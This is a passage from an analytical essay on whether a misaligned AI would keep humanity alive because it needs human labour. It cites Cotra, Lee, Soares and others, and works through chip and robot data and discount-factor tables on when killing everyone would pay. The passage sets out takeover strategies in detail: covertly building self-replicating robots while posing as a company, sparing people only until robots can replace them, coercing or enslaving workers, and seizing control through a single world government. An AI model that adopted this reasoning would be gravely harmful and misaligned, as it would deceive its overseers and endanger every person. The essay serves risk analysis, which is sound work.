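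Hobson answered that the AI should choose the safest route to its best long-term state, not the cheapest. That state is a fleet of self-replicating space probes under its control, and the AI could take a million years to get there without losing much on a cosmic timescale. An AI that was very good at manipulating people would have them build its robots. Otherwise, it could pose online as the head of a small robotics company and let self-replicating machines multiply somewhere remote. Once the machines no longer needed human help, the AI would want everyone dead, even if the robots took ten times as long as people to do each job.

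Hobson also disputes that people are an efficient workforce. Crops capture sunlight about a tenth as well as solar panels, people take years to train, and they can't work near an unshielded reactor. The safety argument doesn't depend on these points, but it does require an AI that hardly discounts the future. For such an AI, a slow, secure workforce is better than a fast one that might turn against it. The AI also loses very little by waiting until the robots are ready, so people stay alive in the meantime.

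### Does every kind policy have an unkind rival?

Arbital's page *You can't get more paperclips that way* gives a more general reason to doubt that an AI's needs would protect people. It argues that if a policy is kind to people and yields some paperclips, an unkind policy will generally yield more. The AI could trade with people for paperclips, but it would get more by taking the people apart and using their atoms to build machines designed to make paperclips. It might keep people because their varied experience could lead to useful suggestions, but it would learn more by storing the contents of their brains and simulating many more minds in many more situations.

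In a thought experiment meant to guard against wishful thinking, the page describes a device that has no mind to persuade and emits whatever signals lead to the most paperclips. That device has every possible policy available, but a real agent can follow the unkind policy only if the necessary technology exists, the agent can survive the changeover, and it has thought of the policy and has good reason to expect it to work.

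Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones that help date the first of these conditions. Cotra calls AI production "adequate" when machines could barely keep making and running AI systems without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up, because their work would no longer be worth their food or the overhead of dealing with them.

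Before adequacy, the unkind policy produces nothing once the existing equipment fails. Between adequacy and supremacy, it can keep producing, but it produces less than keeping people does, so a paperclip maximizer comparing only those two outputs prefers to keep them. The unkind policy produces more only after supremacy. Arbital's claim is therefore plausible for the extremely capable agent it describes, but it fails for an agent that still gains more from people than it uses to keep them.

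The agent also has to know that the rival policy works. If it gives an all-robot economy a 20% chance of producing three times the present output, the expected output is 0.6 times what it has now. It will keep people until it has better evidence, even if the robot economy would have worked. The ordinary automation of industry may provide that evidence.

Once an AI has supremacy, whether it removes people depends on how much it would gain by doing so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. He argues that an AI would trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that removing them looks easier than watching them forever.

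In a comment, Paul Christiano estimated that killing people might give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by something like a month, which would also lose it very little of what it could eventually reach. If the AI gives up so little by sparing people, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the resources. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had perhaps an even chance of killing billions, mostly because an AI in a war with other AIs, or one too weak to control people safely, might not be able to accept the delay.

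Soares replied that the post concerned an AI that is indifferent to people, and that giving an AI even a slight concern for them would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An indifferent AI would still prefer a gain of a trillionth to no gain. How much the AI loses also depends on discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything the AI cares about by about 0.08%, which is small but far more than a billionth.

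### What the AI would have to replace

The electricity supply would probably fail before anything else. Power plants need fuel and continual repairs, and an AI with no robots to provide them would lose electricity long before its chips wore out. Solar panels could keep a small number of computers running for much longer, but an AI running only on those could do far less than one with the world's data centres.

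The chips may last longer than AI Impacts supposed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looked at failure records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the chips in its best-cooled section survived three years. After six years, over 90% of the chips in the coolest positions still worked, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest. Newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable, but Fortune (2025) reported that, according to analysts, Google still runs its own AI chips at full capacity after seven or eight years.

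Owners often retire chips before they fail, for financial reasons. According to CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a working chip loses nearly all its value when its electricity and cooling cost more than its computing is worth. This matters little to an AI that has killed its customers and cannot buy a better chip. If chips kept failing at the rate of Titan's coolest ones, about 70% would still work after 20 years. That figure is optimistic, since old parts tend to fail faster, but it suggests that the AI would have decades rather than years before its chips wore out, if it could keep them powered and cool.

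To make new chips, the AI would need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers with lithography machines. The robots would also have to build somewhere to house the chips. Planned Obsolescence adds that the AI would have to keep finding new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, and protect itself against pollution from its own factories and against geomagnetic storms.

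Robots are still scarce. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The tightest bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output of these gears would support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries.

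Suppose robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that people manage the expansion. They don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which would speed up the expansion after the first few waves.

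How long robots last matters as much as how many are made. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts five years, at most 50 million will be in service at once. If each lasts six months, the maximum is 5 million.

Much of the necessary skill exists only in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI systems on that knowledge before AI had to manage without people, since automating the work is profitable. Failing that, Cotra argues, the systems might learn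 quickly enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

### How soon could AI do without people?

Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this might be true within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

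Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoids more than their bodies do, and software is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is useless to most businesses. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. At 10 million a year, the first 100 million would take ten years even if none broke.

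Lee has reported on robots, and this makes him wary of forecasts that automation will come soon. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. People would then remain essential even in a highly automated economy.

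Cotra's forecast also allows for a path without humanoids, in which very capable AI systems might direct laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. The AI systems would then not need most of today's industry. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find such a path but thinks it could take decades.

Once machines can do all the work, the economy could grow quickly. Damon Binder, interviewed by Forethought, estimates that an economy with free labour that could reproduce itself would double roughly every year. At that rate, an all-robot economy that started with a tenth of today's output would pass today's output in less than four years. But the robots could multiply just as fast while people were still alive and helping, so fast growth shortens the time the AI depends on people without giving it a reason to end that dependence early.

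The record of physical industries supports Lee's forecast better than Cotra's, but Cotra gives more weight to what AI could add to those industries. Denain and Rivière's figures are consistent with both forecasts. Several million robots a year by the end of 2030 would be a huge increase, but we still don't know how many robots self-sufficiency requires or how well they would have to work.

### From years to a threshold

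The formula for a better factory turns these forecasts into a threshold. Let one step be a year, and let the old factory stand for everything that people keep running for the AI. If the AI killed everyone today, production would stop for m years and then resume without people at R times the old level. This pays when R is greater than 1/γᵐ:

| Years without production | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
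|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.11 | 1.010 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 1.22 | 1.020 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.65 | 1.051 |

At γ = 0.99, an AI that needed ten years to replace people would accept the gap if the economy afterward were only 11% more productive. With Lee's median of 50 years, it would accept the gap if that economy were 65% more productive. These forecasts assume that people keep building robots and chip plants, so an AI that killed everyone now would probably take longer than they suggest.

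The chance of never recovering deters the AI more than the delay does. Suppose the new economy would be three times as productive and take ten years to build. At γ = 0.99, keeping people permanently is worth 100, and killing them today is worth 271 if the AI is certain to rebuild. Killing them is therefore worth more only if the chance of rebuilding is above 37%.

The AI can do better than either by keeping people alive for the ten years the robots need to take over, and killing them afterwards. This is worth 281, because production never stops. Killing everyone early is therefore worse, even if the AI is certain it could rebuild. The argument for holding back is strongest here, but it gives the AI a reason to spare people only until the robots can replace them.

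Waiting becomes less attractive if people might stop the AI in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want infrastructure that is independent of people, and to prefer fast plans to slow ones, other things being equal, because a slow plan leaves more time for something to go wrong. One thing that could go wrong is that people build a rival superintelligence. The table below gives the chance of rebuilding that would make it better to kill everyone now than to wait ten years, if the AI loses everything when people stop it:

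| Yearly chance that people stop the AI while it waits | Chance of rebuilding needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 0% | Waiting is always better |
| 1% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 37% |

With a 2% yearly risk and ten years until it can replace people, the AI would have to be 85% sure that it could rebuild an industrial civilisation from whatever they left behind. Nothing about present-day robots or chip plants would justify that confidence. If replacement takes 50 years, the required chance falls to 51%, because the AI has to survive the yearly risk for much longer. But an AI that needs people for longer would presumably also be less able to rebuild without them, so the longer wait doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous. A strong effort to find and shut down misaligned AI gives it more reason to act early, but also makes people more likely to catch it first.

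### Which people does the AI need?

These calculations all treat people as a single supplier that either survives or doesn't, but the agent needs particular work from particular people. If ten drivers can each bring the factory all the wire it uses, the agent loses nothing by harming nine of them.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, around 1% of the world's population or less, and Lee agreed. The true figure depends on how many others are needed to feed, house, treat and train these workers, and an AI that wasn't sure which people it needed would have Neyer's reason to be careful. But even now, its needs give it no clear reason to protect most people.

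The number of people the agent needs could fall long before it reaches zero. Cotra imagines people with no special training wearing cameras and earpieces while an expert AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could manage with only thousands of people for the odd jobs, but Lee thinks those jobs are too widely scattered. If something breaks in a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and there are similar jobs up telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

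AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it hard to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills because those people are so scattered. This is convincing if the AI needs tens of millions of people in many countries, but much less so if it needs only a few thousand. Cotra notes that a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could then be enough to sustain an AI takeover.

An AI that needs workers also doesn't have to treat them well. Ngo asked why an AI wouldn't enslave people, as many rulers have done when they needed cheap labour. Neyer agreed that this was a real risk but didn't see how an AI could do it without a single world government, because countries that remained free would attack its hardware. Neyer therefore expected a hostile AI to start by bringing the world under one government that it could control. Planned Obsolescence also describes it as plausible that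 AI systems could take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. The power-plant operators would be safe as long as the AI needed their electricity, but they would have no say in how it was used.
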